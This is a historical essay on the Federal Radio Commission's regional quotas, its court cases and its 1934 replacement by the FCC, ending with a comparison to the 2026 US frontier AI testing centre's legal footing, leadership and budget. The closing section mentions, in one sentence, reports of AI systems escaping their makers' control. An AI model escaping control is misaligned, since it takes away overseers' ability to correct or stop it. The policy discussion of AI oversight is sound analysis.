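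The radio industry lobbied hard against the amendment. David Sarnoff of the Radio Corporation of America said the bill's technical provisions would help neither listeners nor stations. Commissioner Orestes Caldwell said the rider "would wreck our present wonderful radio broadcasting structure". The Senate confirmed him only narrowly that month, possibly in part because of this remark. Representative Emanuel Celler, a New York Democrat, thought the amendment would severely restrict radio. Even Senator Dill of Washington, who accused the commission of ignoring the fairness clause in the 1927 Act, considered the new wording unworkable.

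Support for the amendment depended more on region than on party. Wallace White, a Maine Republican, sided with Davis because his constituents also wanted better local service. An Oklahoma Democrat threatened to call for an investigation of the "radio trust" if the House dropped the provision. Opponents also could not defeat the whole bill without sending the licensing powers to the Secretary of Commerce. The bill passed by a large margin.

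### Two commands and a borrowing clause

The U.S. Congress declared that people in every zone were entitled to equal radio service, "both of transmission and of reception". It then gave the commission two commands:

- between zones, allocate licences, frequencies, hours and station power equally, "as nearly as possible";
- within each zone, divide all four fairly among the states and territories according to population.

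A station counted against the quota of the state where it had its studio, even if its transmitter was in another state. Without this rule, a New York station could have put its transmitter in New Jersey and counted against New Jersey's quota instead.

Congress also tried to keep unclaimed facilities from going unused. If a zone did not apply for its full share, the commission could license the remainder to applicants from other zones for 90 days at a time. The commission found this borrowing clause practically useless because very few places could spare a facility due to them. Borrowing was also a poor basis for investment, because a borrower could lose the facility as soon as someone in the lending zone asked for it. The 90-day limit itself mattered little, since no broadcasting licence could then last more than three months.

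### What equal shares meant on the ground

The amendment allocated radio service reasonably well by population in four of the zones, which each had 27 or 28 million people, but the West had only 11.3 million. It allocated service badly by territory in every zone. In November 1928, for example, each zone received eight clear channels regardless of its population or area.

| Zone | Clear channels per 10 million people | Clear channels per million square miles |
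|---|---|---|
| First | 2.9 | 62 |
| Second | 2.8 | 32 |
| Third | 2.8 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 3.0 | 12 |
| Fifth | 7.1 | 4.5 |

The West had 2.4 times as many clear channels per person as the Northeast, but about a fourteenth as many per square mile.

Equal power does not give zones of different sizes equal reception. By Hogan's rule, the distance at which listeners receive a given signal strength grows with the square root of a station's power, so the area served grows in proportion to the power. Two zones with equal power can therefore serve about the same number of square miles, which may be most of a small zone but a small part of a large one.

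By Dellinger's working figures, a 5,000-watt station had a range of about 100 miles in good conditions, an area of about 31,400 square miles. Eight such stations covered 251,000 square miles, nearly twice the area of the Northeast but only 14 per cent of the West. Each western station would have needed almost 69,000 watts to cover the same proportion of the West as of the Northeast, more than the commission allowed any station.

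This exaggerates the West's disadvantage, because much of the land was nearly empty and a station in Los Angeles or Seattle could reach many people without covering the desert. But clear channels were meant to serve scattered listeners.

Equal shares also wasted capacity in the large zones. Stations on a shared channel have to be far apart, so the West and South had room for more of them than the Northeast. If every zone had to have the same number, the zone with the least room set the limit for all. The commission also complained that "mathematical equality" made it difficult to exploit other regional differences, such as the three-hour time gap between the coasts and the South's greater freedom to use channels shared with Canada.

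Radio Broadcast pointed out that the amendment would give California twice as much power as Texas, which had about a million more people. The two states' zones had to have equal power, but California would receive 41 per cent of the West's and Texas 19 per cent of the South's. The magazine sarcastically congratulated the amendment's author, "the blatant Mr. Davis", on protecting the interests of the South.

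### At once or gradually

Robinson wanted to move towards equality gradually, but the three-month licences strengthened his colleagues' case for rearranging the whole band at once. The law required the commission to act "when applications are made for licenses or renewals of licenses". Every station had to seek renewal at least four times a year, so the law could be read as leaving the whole band always open to change.

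Robinson could point out that the amendment told the commission to grant or refuse licences, change stations' hours, and raise or lower their power. It did not list moving hundreds of stations to new frequencies, although the 1927 Act had already given the commission the authority to do so.

The commissioners also disagreed about what to count. Some thought each zone should have the same number of licensed stations, even if many were on the air for only part of the day. Others would have counted two stations that shared time in one zone as equal to one full-time station in another. Counting licences would have allowed the commission to satisfy the law on paper by giving an underserved zone many stations that each broadcast for only a few hours.

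Less than eight months after the law passed, the majority's approach had given every zone the same number of clear channels. The commission then left the remaining imbalances mostly to individual applications, much as Robinson had wanted, and progress toward equality nearly stopped.

### A price for every station

The commission first measured quotas by counting full-time places. In 1928 it estimated that the country could have 320 stations on the air at once at night without objectionable interference: 40 of at least 5,000 watts, 130 of 250 to 1,000 watts, and 150 of 100 watts or less. Each zone was due a fifth of each group, and each state a share of that fifth.

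Nearly all the state shares were fractions. Delaware, with 0.83 per cent of its zone's population, would have been due about a fifteenth of a large station. The method also could not offset a surplus of small stations against a shortage of large ones, so the commission could not tell whether a state had too much radio overall. Stations that operated only by day, or for limited hours on a clear channel, did not count.

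General Order 92, adopted on 17 June 1930, replaced the three counts with a single measure, the quota unit. The Federal Radio Commission gave each type of station a value in these units.

| Type of station | Quota units |
|---|---|
| Full time, 5,000 watts or more, alone on its channel at night | 5 |
| Full time, 5,000 watts or more, with another station on the channel at least 2,000 miles away | 4 |
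| Full time, 5,000 watts or more, with another station on the channel closer than that | 2 |
| Full time, 1,000 watts, shared channel | 1 |
| Full time, 500 watts, shared channel | 0.6 |
| Full time, 250 watts, shared channel | 0.4 |
| Full time, 100 watts or less, shared channel | 0.2 |
| Daytime only, 5,000 watts | 1.5 |
| Daytime only, 2,500 watts | 0.75 |
| Daytime only, 1,000 watts or less | Half the full-time value |

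If a station used more power by day than at night, the commission scored day and night separately and added the results. A station with 500 watts at night and 1,000 by day counted as 0.3 for the night (half of 0.6) plus 0.5 for the day, or 0.8 in all. Stations that shared time split the value between them. From 1931 the commission counted each night hour as two day hours in dividing it, so a station that had the whole day and one that had the whole evening counted equally against the quota.

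Eight days after adopting the order, the commission set the national total at 400 units, or 80 for each zone. It based the figure on its judgement of how many stations could operate without objectionable interference.

The scale made no distinction above 5,000 watts, so a clear-channel station could increase its power tenfold without using any more of its state's quota, although Congress had named power as one of the four things to equalise. This mattered in November 1931, when the commission allowed eight clear-channel stations to go up to 50,000 watts and another 11 to go up to 25,000, according to its *FRC Annual Report Fiscal Year 1932*.

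Small stations, by contrast, used up a lot of a region's quota for their power. Twenty-five 100-watt stations counted for as many units as one 50,000-watt station but had only a twentieth of its power combined. The commission's engineering reason was that even a weak station could interfere with distant stations at night.

A full-time clear-channel station counted as five units, which was more than the entire quota of 20 of the 48 states by the 1932 figures. South Carolina, for instance, was due 4.83. The commission wanted long-distance stations to serve thinly populated states, but it counted any of those 20 states as overserved if it had even one such station.

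Stations had been measuring their power in several ways that did not agree, which made it impossible to compare them fairly. In May 1930 the commission prescribed standard methods, partly because it needed reliable figures for the quotas under the unit system.

### Illinois, step by step

Illinois had the largest surplus of any state. The figures below come from Broadcasting's *Broad Inequalities Still Found In Zone and State Allocations* (1932).

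1. **Population share.** Illinois had 7,630,654 people and its zone had 27,105,078, so its share was 28.15 per cent.
2. **Quota.** That share of the zone's 80 units is 22.52 units.
3. **Units in use.** The stations with studios in Illinois added up to 34.76 units.
4. **Balance.** Illinois was 12.24 units over its quota, or 54 per cent.

The commission could have removed Illinois's surplus by closing two full-time clear-channel stations, two full-time 1,000-watt stations and one 100-watt station. Most of the state's large stations were in Chicago, and their owners could afford to fight closure.

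The same calculation for other states shows how much depended on a state's zone. The last column divides each state's units by its population, a ratio the quota system did not use.

| State | Units due | Units in use | Over or under quota | Units per million people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois | 22.52 | 34.76 | +54% | 4.6 |
| California | 36.86 | 36.44 | –1% | 6.4 |
| New York | 35.07 | 38.17 | +9% | 3.0 |
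| Pennsylvania | 27.63 | 20.29 | –27% | 2.1 |
| Texas | 16.22 | 22.67 | +40% | 3.9 |
| Tennessee | 7.29 | 12.83 | +76% | 4.9 |
| Florida | 4.09 | 8.45 | +107% | 5.8 |
| South Carolina | 4.83 | 1.70 | –65% | 1.0 |
| Utah | 3.30 | 6.60 | +100% | 13.0 |

California was slightly under quota, although it had 40 per cent more radio per person than Illinois, the state most over quota. New York was over quota with less than half as much radio per person as California.

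### General Order 102

By June 1930 the South, Midwest and West were over quota. On 8 January 1931 the commission adopted General Order 102, which the Federal Radio Commission printed with an explanation in its annual report. The order stopped the commission from granting anything that would increase the total of a zone or state that already had its full share. The rules for applicants depended on where they were:

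- In a state that had its full quota, an applicant had to ask for facilities that another station in the same state was using.
- In an under-quota state in a full zone, the applicant had to ask for facilities in use in an over-quota state in that zone.
- In an under-quota state in an under-quota zone, the applicant could also ask for facilities from an over-quota state in an over-quota zone.

In general, an applicant for a local station had to aim at another local station, and the same applied to regional and clear-channel stations.

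This was a sensible way to stop the imbalance from growing. It also meant that in most of the country a newcomer could get on the air only by taking someone else's place, which made a contested hearing almost certain. Owners of good assignments often had to defend them against several applicants in turn, and could not recover their costs even when they won. The commission tried to hear competing claims together to save owners repeated trips to Washington.

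The appeals court accepted quotas as a proper consideration. In *WHB Broadcasting Co. v. Federal Radio Commission*, it took into account that the Midwest was 16.60 units over quota and Missouri 1.28 over. It held that the commission had to consider the interests of listeners across the country.

The strict version of the order lasted just over a year. Under new rules in force from 1 February 1932, the commission could disregard the order when a new or larger station would not cause interference. *Broadcasting* reported that the commission tended to use this freedom to add facilities in states that already had more than their quota.

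### The results by 1932

On 1 May 1932, Broadcasting reported that three of the five zones were over quota and that the country as a whole was nearly 36 units over. The table also gives the commission's own figures and a later set, printed beside Broadcasting's *Elder CBS Report* (1932).

| Zone (80 units due) | June 1930 | June 1931 | Spring 1932 | June 1932 | November 1932 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
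| First | 74.2 | 75.8 | 74.8 | 75.3 | 75.4 |
| Second | 69.3 | 72.3 | 72.8 | 72.7 | 72.9 |
| Third | 89.2 | 92.5 | 92.8 | 93.6 | 92.9 |
| Fourth | 96.1 | 99.7 | 101.1 | 100.6 | 101.1 |
| Fifth | 93.8 | 93.0 | 93.8 | 93.8 | 94.6 |
| **Total (400 due)** | **422.6** | **433.4** | **435.3** | **436.0** | **436.8** |

In 1928 the South had less power than any other zone, but by 1930 it was well over its quota. The two measures are not strictly comparable, because the unit scale ignored differences above 5,000 watts, but the scoring is very unlikely to account for such a large change. Most of the change probably came from the reallocation of November 1928.

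After 1930 the quotas did very little to reduce the differences between zones. The gap between the zones with the most and the fewest units was 26.7 units in June 1930 and 27.9 two years later. The national total of units kept rising, even while the number of stations was falling, though it rose more slowly after General Order 102. In June 1932, 397 stations were broadcasting simultaneously at night, 77 more than the maximum the commission had set in 1928.

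The commission did even worse at dividing radio facilities among the states within each zone. The South's surplus was mostly in Texas, Tennessee and Florida, while South Carolina and Mississippi remained far below their quotas. Tennessee, Davis's own state, was 76 per cent over its quota.

Some of the shortages were also misleading. In June 1932 the first zone was 4.74 units short, but 3.80 of those were Puerto Rico's. The island's 1.5 million people entitled it to 4.30 units, and it was using half a unit. The rest of the zone was close to its quota, only 0.94 units short. In 1930 the commission had asked Congress to take Puerto Rico, the Virgin Islands, Hawaii and Alaska out of the zones and give them separate quotas.

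The commission called the distribution a "fair balance" in both 1930 and 1931, and expected it to improve gradually as stations closed and their places went to states below their quotas. *Broadcasting*, a trade magazine, argued that the figures proved the law futile and that nobody could enforce it without drastic changes that would lead to endless lawsuits. The figures support the magazine's view, though its readers were the station owners who would have brought the lawsuits.

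### The Nelson Brothers case

One attempt to enforce the state quotas reached the Supreme Court. WJKS in Gary, Indiana, applied for full-time use of 560 kilocycles, a channel that the Chicago stations WIBO and WPCC shared. The Nelson Brothers Bond and Mortgage Company owned WIBO, and the North Shore Church owned WPCC. Indiana was then 2.08 units under its quota, and Illinois was 12.49 over.

An examiner recommended refusing WJKS's application, but the commission granted it in 1931 and ordered both Chicago stations off the air. The commission cited WJKS's service to the many immigrants in the steel towns around Gary. It also found that Chicago listeners could hear the same types of programme on other stations. The exchange did not change the zone's total, because Indiana and Illinois were both in the Midwestern zone.

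The owners appealed, and a divided Court of Appeals reversed the decision as arbitrary and capricious. Both Chicago stations had served their listeners for years, and nobody had shown that they had broken the rules. If a good record could not protect a station from a change in the state totals, any station in an over-quota state could lose its license.

In May 1933 the Supreme Court sided with the commission. It held that Congress had the power to distribute radio facilities among the states, and that the commission could close stations in one state to achieve a fairer division. The owners had invested knowing that the government controlled licences. The Court also held that the public interest standard did not give the commission unlimited power. When the commission adjusted the balance between states, it had to weigh how much service the public would gain.

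The decision gave the commission strong legal backing for the quotas, but enforcing them could be slow and artificial. A full-time 1,000-watt assignment was worth one unit, so Illinois would have needed about a dozen similar cases to get down to its quota, and this one had taken more than a year and a half in the courts. The quota accounts recorded a transfer from Illinois to Indiana, but Gary is close enough to Chicago that the winning station could serve many of the same listeners.

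The 1934 transfer of KYW from Chicago to Philadelphia made more difference. The station had to move because it was using a clear channel that belonged to the second zone. If KYW counted for the full five units, its move alone would have cut Pennsylvania's shortage by about two-thirds.

### What the quotas cost a small staff

The quotas strained the commission most in the summer of 1928, when it had few staff and three commissioners were busy with the new allocation. The commission delayed work on other radio services, and in October it again extended the old licences of coastal, ship, amateur and experimental stations, giving the Davis Amendment as one of the reasons.

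The requirement for equal zones also complicated later engineering work. In 1930 the engineering division, which had only eight engineers and nine clerks that June, spent several months comparing hundreds of ways to rearrange the clear channels to reduce interference between stations on nearby frequencies. The plan it chose kept eight channels in each zone. Three station owners obtained court orders against the plan, and the commission dropped it the following March.

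Any estimate of what the quota system cost to run is largely a guess. If by 1931 it took up the time of two engineers, two lawyers, two of the four examiners and two clerks, that would be eight of the commission's 132 employees, or 6 per cent, and about $27,000 of its spending that year (roughly half a million dollars today). The true figure could easily have been half or twice that. Many of the hearings would have happened anyway, since there were more applicants than channels under any rule.

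People outside the commission also bore the cost. General Order 102 made applicants pick a rival, who then needed a lawyer and often an engineer. In late 1932, nine applicants were competing for the assignment of two Los Angeles-area stations that an examiner had recommended closing.

### The case for equal shares

The amendment's supporters had a better case than the engineers' objections suggest. Congress had promised equality of transmission as well as reception. A strong signal from New York might reach a farmer in Mississippi on a winter night, but it would not carry Mississippi news or give the state's politicians and businesses a chance to broadcast. Dividing transmitter power equally among the regions could help people in each region get on the air, even though it could not make reception equal.

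The amendment's supporters had reason to distrust a vaguer standard. The 1927 Act already required "equitable" service, but a year later the South still had far less broadcasting power than the North. A commission that judged stations by their record would favour the regions where radio had started earliest. A numerical rule was crude, but members of Congress could check whether the commission was following it.

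In the 1930 census, about 5 per cent of families in Mississippi and 8 per cent in South Carolina had a radio, compared with 58 per cent in New York. Opponents of the quotas could argue that the South had fewer stations because it had fewer listeners. But the shortage of stations may also have kept ownership down, since people have little reason to buy a receiver where there is not much to hear, and the figures do not show which came first. Poverty and the lack of electricity in the countryside must also have reduced ownership.

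The supporters' case justifies the correction of 1928 better than it justifies permanent quotas. By 1928, the commission had left a large gap between regions and showed no sign of closing it. But by the early 1930s, the South and West were over their limits, and the law passed to help them made it harder to open new stations there.

### Repeal

Congress nevertheless kept the quotas when it replaced the commission in 1934. Section 307(b) of the Communications Act repeated the Davis Amendment's requirements but let the new Federal Communications Commission license extra stations of up to 100 watts outside the quotas, provided they served the public and did not interfere with others. These stations had counted as only 0.2 units each, so the exception helped small towns without changing the balance among large stations.

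The new commission soon asked Congress to repeal the rule. In May 1935 its chairman wrote to the Senate committee responsible for radio that the quotas were "contrary to natural laws". He argued that they had concentrated frequencies in centres of population and kept new stations out of thinly populated states even where there was room for them. Small zones had ample service while large ones had too little. He added that the law was very difficult to administer and could not produce equal service.

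Some of the problems he blamed on the amendment predated it, since stations had crowded into the big cities well before 1928. He was right that the large zones had unused room, which followed from the same geography that the old commission had described to Congress seven years earlier.

Congress repealed the quotas on 5 June 1936 and restored wording close to that of the 1927 Act. The number of stations rose modestly, but most of the channel plan drawn up under the quotas stayed in place. WJKS, by then called WIND, later moved from Gary to Chicago.

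## Replacement by the Federal Communications Commission in 1934

In December 1929 Congress let the commission keep its powers until the law provided otherwise, and in June 1934 it passed a law replacing the commission with the Federal Communications Commission. Different parts of the government regulated radio, telephones and telegraphs, and President Franklin Roosevelt wanted a single body to regulate all three. Congress was not mainly punishing the commission for its record in broadcasting.

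### Divided oversight

The Interstate Commerce Commission, whose main job was regulating railways, had held limited powers over telephone, telegraph and cable companies since 1910. The Postmaster General also had some powers over telegraph companies. Network radio involved two regulators because programmes travelled to distant stations over telephone lines. The radio commission licensed the stations, while the Interstate Commerce Commission had authority over the company that connected them.

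Frank McManamy of the Interstate Commerce Commission told senators in March 1934 that the commission's work on communications had been "rather light" (Senate Committee on Interstate Commerce, *Federal Communications Commission*, 1934). Companies had filed 285 applications to merge, only six of them in 1933. Customers rarely complained about rates, perhaps because they were satisfied or because they didn't expect the commission to help.

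McManamy also described a shortage of money. To judge whether a telephone company's rates are fair, a regulator needs to know what the company's property is worth. The Interstate Commerce Commission had never valued the telephone companies' property, because Congress had not voted enough money. The commission had also cut the staff who valued telegraph companies, and had not finished valuing the two largest, Western Union and Postal Telegraph.

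### The administration's study

In 1933 Roosevelt had a committee under Daniel Roper, the Secretary of Commerce, study the question. The newsletter of the National Association of Broadcasters, NAB (1933), listed eleven members. Four had worked or still worked for the radio commission: its former chief engineer J. H. Dellinger, the Navy's S. C. Hooper, the former commissioner Charles Saltzman and its secretary at the time, Herbert Pettey. Senator Clarence Dill and Representative Sam Rayburn, who later sponsored the two main bills, were also members.

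The committee found American communications better than those of other countries and preferred private to public ownership. Roper told NAB that the country needed a more definite policy on regulation, under either a commission or a government department. The House and Senate had fought over the same choice in 1926. According to the Museum of Broadcast Communications' *Communications Act of 1934*, the study criticised the division of powers among agencies and recommended a single regulator.

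In early February 1934 Roosevelt also asked for a separate survey of broadcasting (NAB, 1934). He sent his proposal to Congress about three weeks later, probably too soon for anyone to have finished the survey. In *A Recommendation for the Creation of the Federal Communications Commission* (1934), he asked Congress to transfer the existing powers to a new body that year. It would then study the companies and suggest further laws for the next session.

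### Two bills

Dill's bill would have repealed the Radio Act of 1927 and replaced it with a revised version. Rayburn's bill would have abolished the Federal Radio Commission but kept the Act, which the new commission would administer.

Henry Bellows, one of the first commissioners and by then a CBS executive, told the senators on behalf of the broadcasters that they accepted the new agency but objected to the ten words in Dill's bill that repealed the Radio Act. He said that seven years of court decisions had settled what the Act meant, and that new wording would leave the agency without its best legal guide. He also argued that Roosevelt had asked Congress to transfer the existing powers first and change the law later.

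This was a good argument for saving a new agency's lawyers work. McManamy made a similar point about the rules for telephone and telegraph companies, which Dill had largely copied from railway law that the courts had already interpreted. But broadcasters had also done well under the 1927 Act and had little reason to want Congress to reconsider it.

One clause in Dill's bill would have hurt the largest stations. It apparently allowed a second station on a clear channel if it was at least 2,200 miles from the first. A critic in the industry told the Heinl Report (1934) that Congress should not tell engineers what to do, and predicted that the minimum distance would keep shrinking until the clear channels disappeared. Congress left the clause out of the final Act.

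Eugene Sykes, by then the radio commission's chairman, endorsed its replacement. He asked the senators to drop the regional quotas, for the same reasons the new commission would give in 1935. Dill asked what assurance he had that a future commission would distribute stations more fairly than the first had before Congress imposed the quotas. Sykes replied that the new commission would benefit from the old one's experience. Dill was plainly still annoyed about a decision from 1927, seven years earlier.

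Critics of commercial radio wanted Congress to reserve a fixed percentage of broadcasting facilities for non-profit programmes or organisations. Congress told the new commission to study the idea and report by February 1935. In the autumn of 1934 the commission heard more than 100 witnesses, whose testimony filled more than 13,000 pages. Educational stations got no reserved frequencies until FM broadcasting began in 1941, according to the Museum of Broadcast Communications.

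Two Republican senators, Lester Dickinson and Thomas Schall, called the bill an attempt to censor the press through the telegraph companies, according to Benton's *Reaction to Regulation*. But the bill caused little controversy overall. Congress repealed the Radio Act, as Dill wanted, but copied most of it into the new law, which gave the broadcasters most of what they wanted. Roosevelt signed the Communications Act on 19 June 1934.

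### What the Act changed

The table compares the radio commission's legal position with the provisions of the 1934 Act, as reprinted in Udell's *Radio Laws of the United States* (1972).

| | Federal Radio Commission | Federal Communications Commission |
|---|---|---|
| Commissioners | Five, one from each zone | Seven, from anywhere in the country |
| Full term | Six years | Seven years, with one term ending each year |
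| Chairman | Elected by the commissioners | Chosen by the President |
| Routine licences | Commissioners approve each one | Commissioners may delegate them |
| Top pay for chief engineer and general counsel | $10,000 | $9,000 |
| Lawyers | Outside the civil service | Mostly inside it |
| Ban on financial interests | Commissioners | Commissioners and employees |
| Notice before revoking a licence | 30 days | 15 days |

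The commissioners no longer had to approve every routine licence themselves, which was the most useful change for a small staff. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) could delegate this work to one commissioner or a board of employees, and anyone who disliked the result could ask for a rehearing. The commissioners could not delegate contested cases with public testimony unless the parties agreed, so they and their examiners still handled the slowest part of the work.

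Congress also let the commissioners split into up to three divisions, each able to decide cases in its own field. On 17 July 1934 the FCC set up divisions for broadcasting, telegraphs and telephones. Each had two members plus the chairman, who sat on all three. The FCC had two more commissioners than the Federal Radio Commission, but only three of the seven dealt regularly with broadcasting.

Sykes told the senators that none of his lawyers belonged to the civil service, which protected staff from political hiring and firing. Senator Burton Wheeler answered, "You need lawyers, not politicians, down there." Congress put most of the lawyers into the civil service but took the chief engineer and up to three assistants out of it. This made it easier for the FCC to recruit senior engineers quickly, but also for politicians to influence who got the jobs.

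The Communications Act of 1934 extended to employees a ban on financial interests that had applied only to commissioners since 1927. A consulting engineer could no longer join the staff while he owned shares in a radio company. The ban still did not cover unpaid advisers who worked for someone else, or stop commissioners from taking jobs in the industry after they left.

Dill's original bill would also have allowed the President to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or misconduct, but Congress dropped that clause. The commissioners therefore had no explicit protection against dismissal, although their terms were longer than their predecessors'. The President also chose their chairman.

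### A handover without a gap

The 1934 Act avoided a repeat of the unfunded start of 1927 and the twelve-day lapse of 1928. The new commission's seats existed from 1 July, but the radio commission kept its powers until four of the seven new commissioners had taken office. All seven took the oath on 11 July.

When the FCC replaced the Federal Radio Commission in 1934, it received the radio commission's files, furniture, monitoring stations and unspent money. It could spend the money on any of its new duties, without the usual requirement to spread it over the year. It could keep every employee it needed at the same grade and pay. Rules, licences and orders stayed in force until the FCC changed them, and hearings and lawsuits continued where they had stopped.

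Congress gave the FCC less help with regulating telephone and telegraph companies. The FCC could now set their rates, suspend increases for up to three months, value their property and decide whether they could build new lines. The Interstate Commerce Commission had to hand over its records, but the Act did not transfer any of its staff or money. The FCC could ask that commission to finish the valuations already under way, but its own staff, who knew radio, had to learn the rest of the work of regulating the American Telephone and Telegraph Company.

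Sykes and Thad Brown were the only commissioners who moved to the new commission. Roosevelt gave Sykes the full seven-year term and Brown six years. The Act abolished the old seats, which ended Harold Lafount's term about seven months early and James Hanley's about a year and a half early. William Starbuck's term had run out in February.

Irvin Stewart, who had represented the State Department on Roper's committee, was one of the five newcomers. Hooper had seemed certain to be another, but according to the Heinl Report, his appointment met strong objections. Roosevelt had named Anning Prall, a New York congressman, to the old commission, but Prall never took his seat. He could not join the FCC until January 1935 because he belonged to the Congress that had created it. Hampson Gary resigned on 1 January after less than six months, and Prall took his place.

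### The first year's money and staff

The Federal Radio Commission's last annual report covers the year to June 1933. The table compares it with the *First Annual Report of the Federal Communications Commission* (1936).

| | Radio commission, year to June 1933 | FCC, year to June 1935 |
|---|---|---|
| Money voted | $872,000 | $1,146,885 |
| Spent on salaries | $724,300 | $893,571 |
| Spent on equipment | $12,259 | $131,165 |
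| Staff at end of year | 237 | 442 |
| Broadcasting stations at end of year | 599 | 623 |

The FCC's budget, worth roughly $28 million today, was about a third larger than the radio commission's. The FCC started with 233 employees, almost the same number as the radio commission had a year earlier, and nearly doubled its staff by the following June. Spending on salaries rose by only 23 per cent, presumably because many of the new employees arrived late in the year.

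Almost all the staff growth was in Washington, where the FCC added lawyers and clerks and the total rose from 121 to 329. The field service, which checked on stations and most of which had come from the Commerce Department in 1932, grew from 112 people to 113.

The new telephone and telegraph duties must have occupied many of the new employees. The FCC's lawyers sent out 7,000 questionnaires to find out which companies the law covered. They also received 332 applications from people wanting to hold positions in more than one company, and wrote a 953-page digest of a single hearing on telegraph rates. In March 1935 Congress ordered a full investigation of the American Telephone and Telegraph Company, including its profits on equipment and the reasons its rates had not fallen with other prices.

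Radio work also grew. Broadcasting applications rose from 2,690 to 3,652 in a year, partly because of the new quota exemption for small stations. The FCC inherited two examiners and had seven by June 1935, but the number of cases waiting for an examiner's report still rose from 10 to 67 because Congress had added new work at the same time.

The FCC still depended on Congress for money each year, and on the President and the Senate to fill its seats. It still could not suspend a station's licence for a minor offence, a power the old commission had requested in 1930. The vague public interest standard also remained. In January 1939 Roosevelt wrote in *Letter Recommending Reorganization of the Federal Communications Commission* (1939) that he was "thoroughly dissatisfied" with the FCC's legal framework and administrative machinery. He asked Congress for policies so clear that a new body would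 have no trouble interpreting them. The letter does not list specific faults, so it is weak evidence about any particular provision, but it suggests that merging the regulators had not solved the problem of vague instructions.

### The dial the FCC inherited

By 1934 the Federal Radio Commission had settled most of what mattered to large broadcasters. Its channel plan dated from November 1928, when the commission still depended on temporary extensions. The FCC could have changed the plan, but in its first year it mostly filled the remaining gaps.

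The FCC authorised 39 new stations, 31 of them outside the quotas, and put 33 on the six channels that the old commission had reserved for local stations. It deleted seven stations. Five existed only as construction permits, one owner let his licence expire, and another gave his up. Two more stations merged with others. The FCC forced no working station off the air that year, perhaps because the new commissioners were busy with telephones and telegraphs, or because they were satisfied with the plan.

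The 1934 Act also made it harder to repeat the reallocation of 1928. The FCC had to hold a public hearing before changing a station's frequency, power or hours against the owner's wishes, which the old commission had not needed to do. It could not avoid this by waiting for licences to expire, because it also had to offer a hearing before refusing a renewal. Moving most of the country's stations could therefore have required hundreds of hearings, and the FCC's examiners heard only 199 cases of all kinds in their first year.

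## The legal footing, leadership and resources of US frontier AI oversight in 2026

The radio commission was created by statute, though it had no money when it first met in March 1927. CAISSI, the Commerce Department centre that tests frontier AI, has no statute behind it in December 2026, and its budget is small. No federal body licenses frontier models, and developers decide whether to submit a new model for government testing. Members of Congress have proposed several laws that would give the government more authority.

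### A testing centre without a statute

The Biden administration announced the centre in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. It belongs to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), formerly the Bureau of Standards, which lent J. H. Dellinger to the radio commission. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their new models.

The centre has changed its name twice under President Trump. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes this as a shift in emphasis from safety to standards and innovation. By October 2026 it was the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence".

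Congress has never formally authorised the centre, as FedScoop reported in June, so the Commerce Department was able to create and rename it without a vote and could probably close it the same way. The centre has no sunset date, but no law guarantees that it will exist next year.

Without a statute, the centre has no power to demand a model or delay its release. An executive order asks developers to submit new models for review, but they can decline. In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, Trump asked the leading companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By early November his administration had not explained how it would check whether they complied.

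Other agencies also have AI work. According to Akin Gump's *Trump Administration and House Lawmakers Launch New AI Governance Initiatives*, the June 2026 executive order told the Treasury, the National Security Agency and two cybersecurity offices to set up a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws. AI developers would take part voluntarily. The order also gave the government's personnel office until 1 August to expand recruitment of cybersecurity specialists. A later president can revoke such orders, as Trump did in January 2025 with Biden's main order on AI.

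### Leadership

In April 2026 the centre's director lost the job within days of being hired. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. The head of NIST then became acting director while still running the institute. The centre had been without a permanent head for 111 days on 8 November, when the Associated Press described the situation in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

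The White House has taken a larger part in running the centre. On 12 October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by the news site The Information that three senior CAISSI officials would move to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the centre about six months earlier, around the time it lost its director. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown why the centre's leaders needed to be closer to White House decisions on AI.

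The Associated Press gave a slightly different account. Two former officials told the AP that CAISSI officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Both accounts rely on unnamed sources, and they may describe the same arrangement at different stages. Neither mentions a change in the law. Officially, the centre is still part of the Commerce Department. Trump has also named Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, as his "AI czar" to coordinate the government's AI work.

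Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or suppress findings that the industry disliked. Others thought closer ties to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. Both could happen, since a president can give more money to an office whose findings he controls.

### Money, staff and publications

CAISI receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Adjusted for inflation, that is five times what the radio commission had in its first full fiscal year and close to what it had in 1931.

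That money buys far fewer people now, because pay has risen much faster than prices. If an AI specialist costs the government $250,000 a year in salary, benefits and office costs, $10 million pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. The radio commission employed 132 people in 1931 on a slightly smaller budget. The $250,000 is a guess, but CAISI would still be small if the true figure were lower. The Associated Press called the centre "tiny" and reported that staff had been leaving.

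The centre has also stopped publishing its research. Its earlier publications included a 2025 evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. In August 2026 members of Congress began asking why its reports on AI safety had stopped. The centre may still be testing models and giving the results to officials, but outsiders can no longer judge the quality of its work. By August OpenAI, whose models the centre tests, had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

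### The June drafts

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The draft would have given the centre a basis in law. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the Secretary of Commerce would appoint the director, and the centre would write voluntary guidelines and standards for AI security, evaluate AI systems and monitor progress in the field.

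The draft authorised $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029, ten times the centre's present budget and more than the British centre's. Congress would still have had to appropriate the money each year. The first of those fiscal years began on 1 October 2026.

The draft also preempted some state AI laws, barring them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A safety group complained that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

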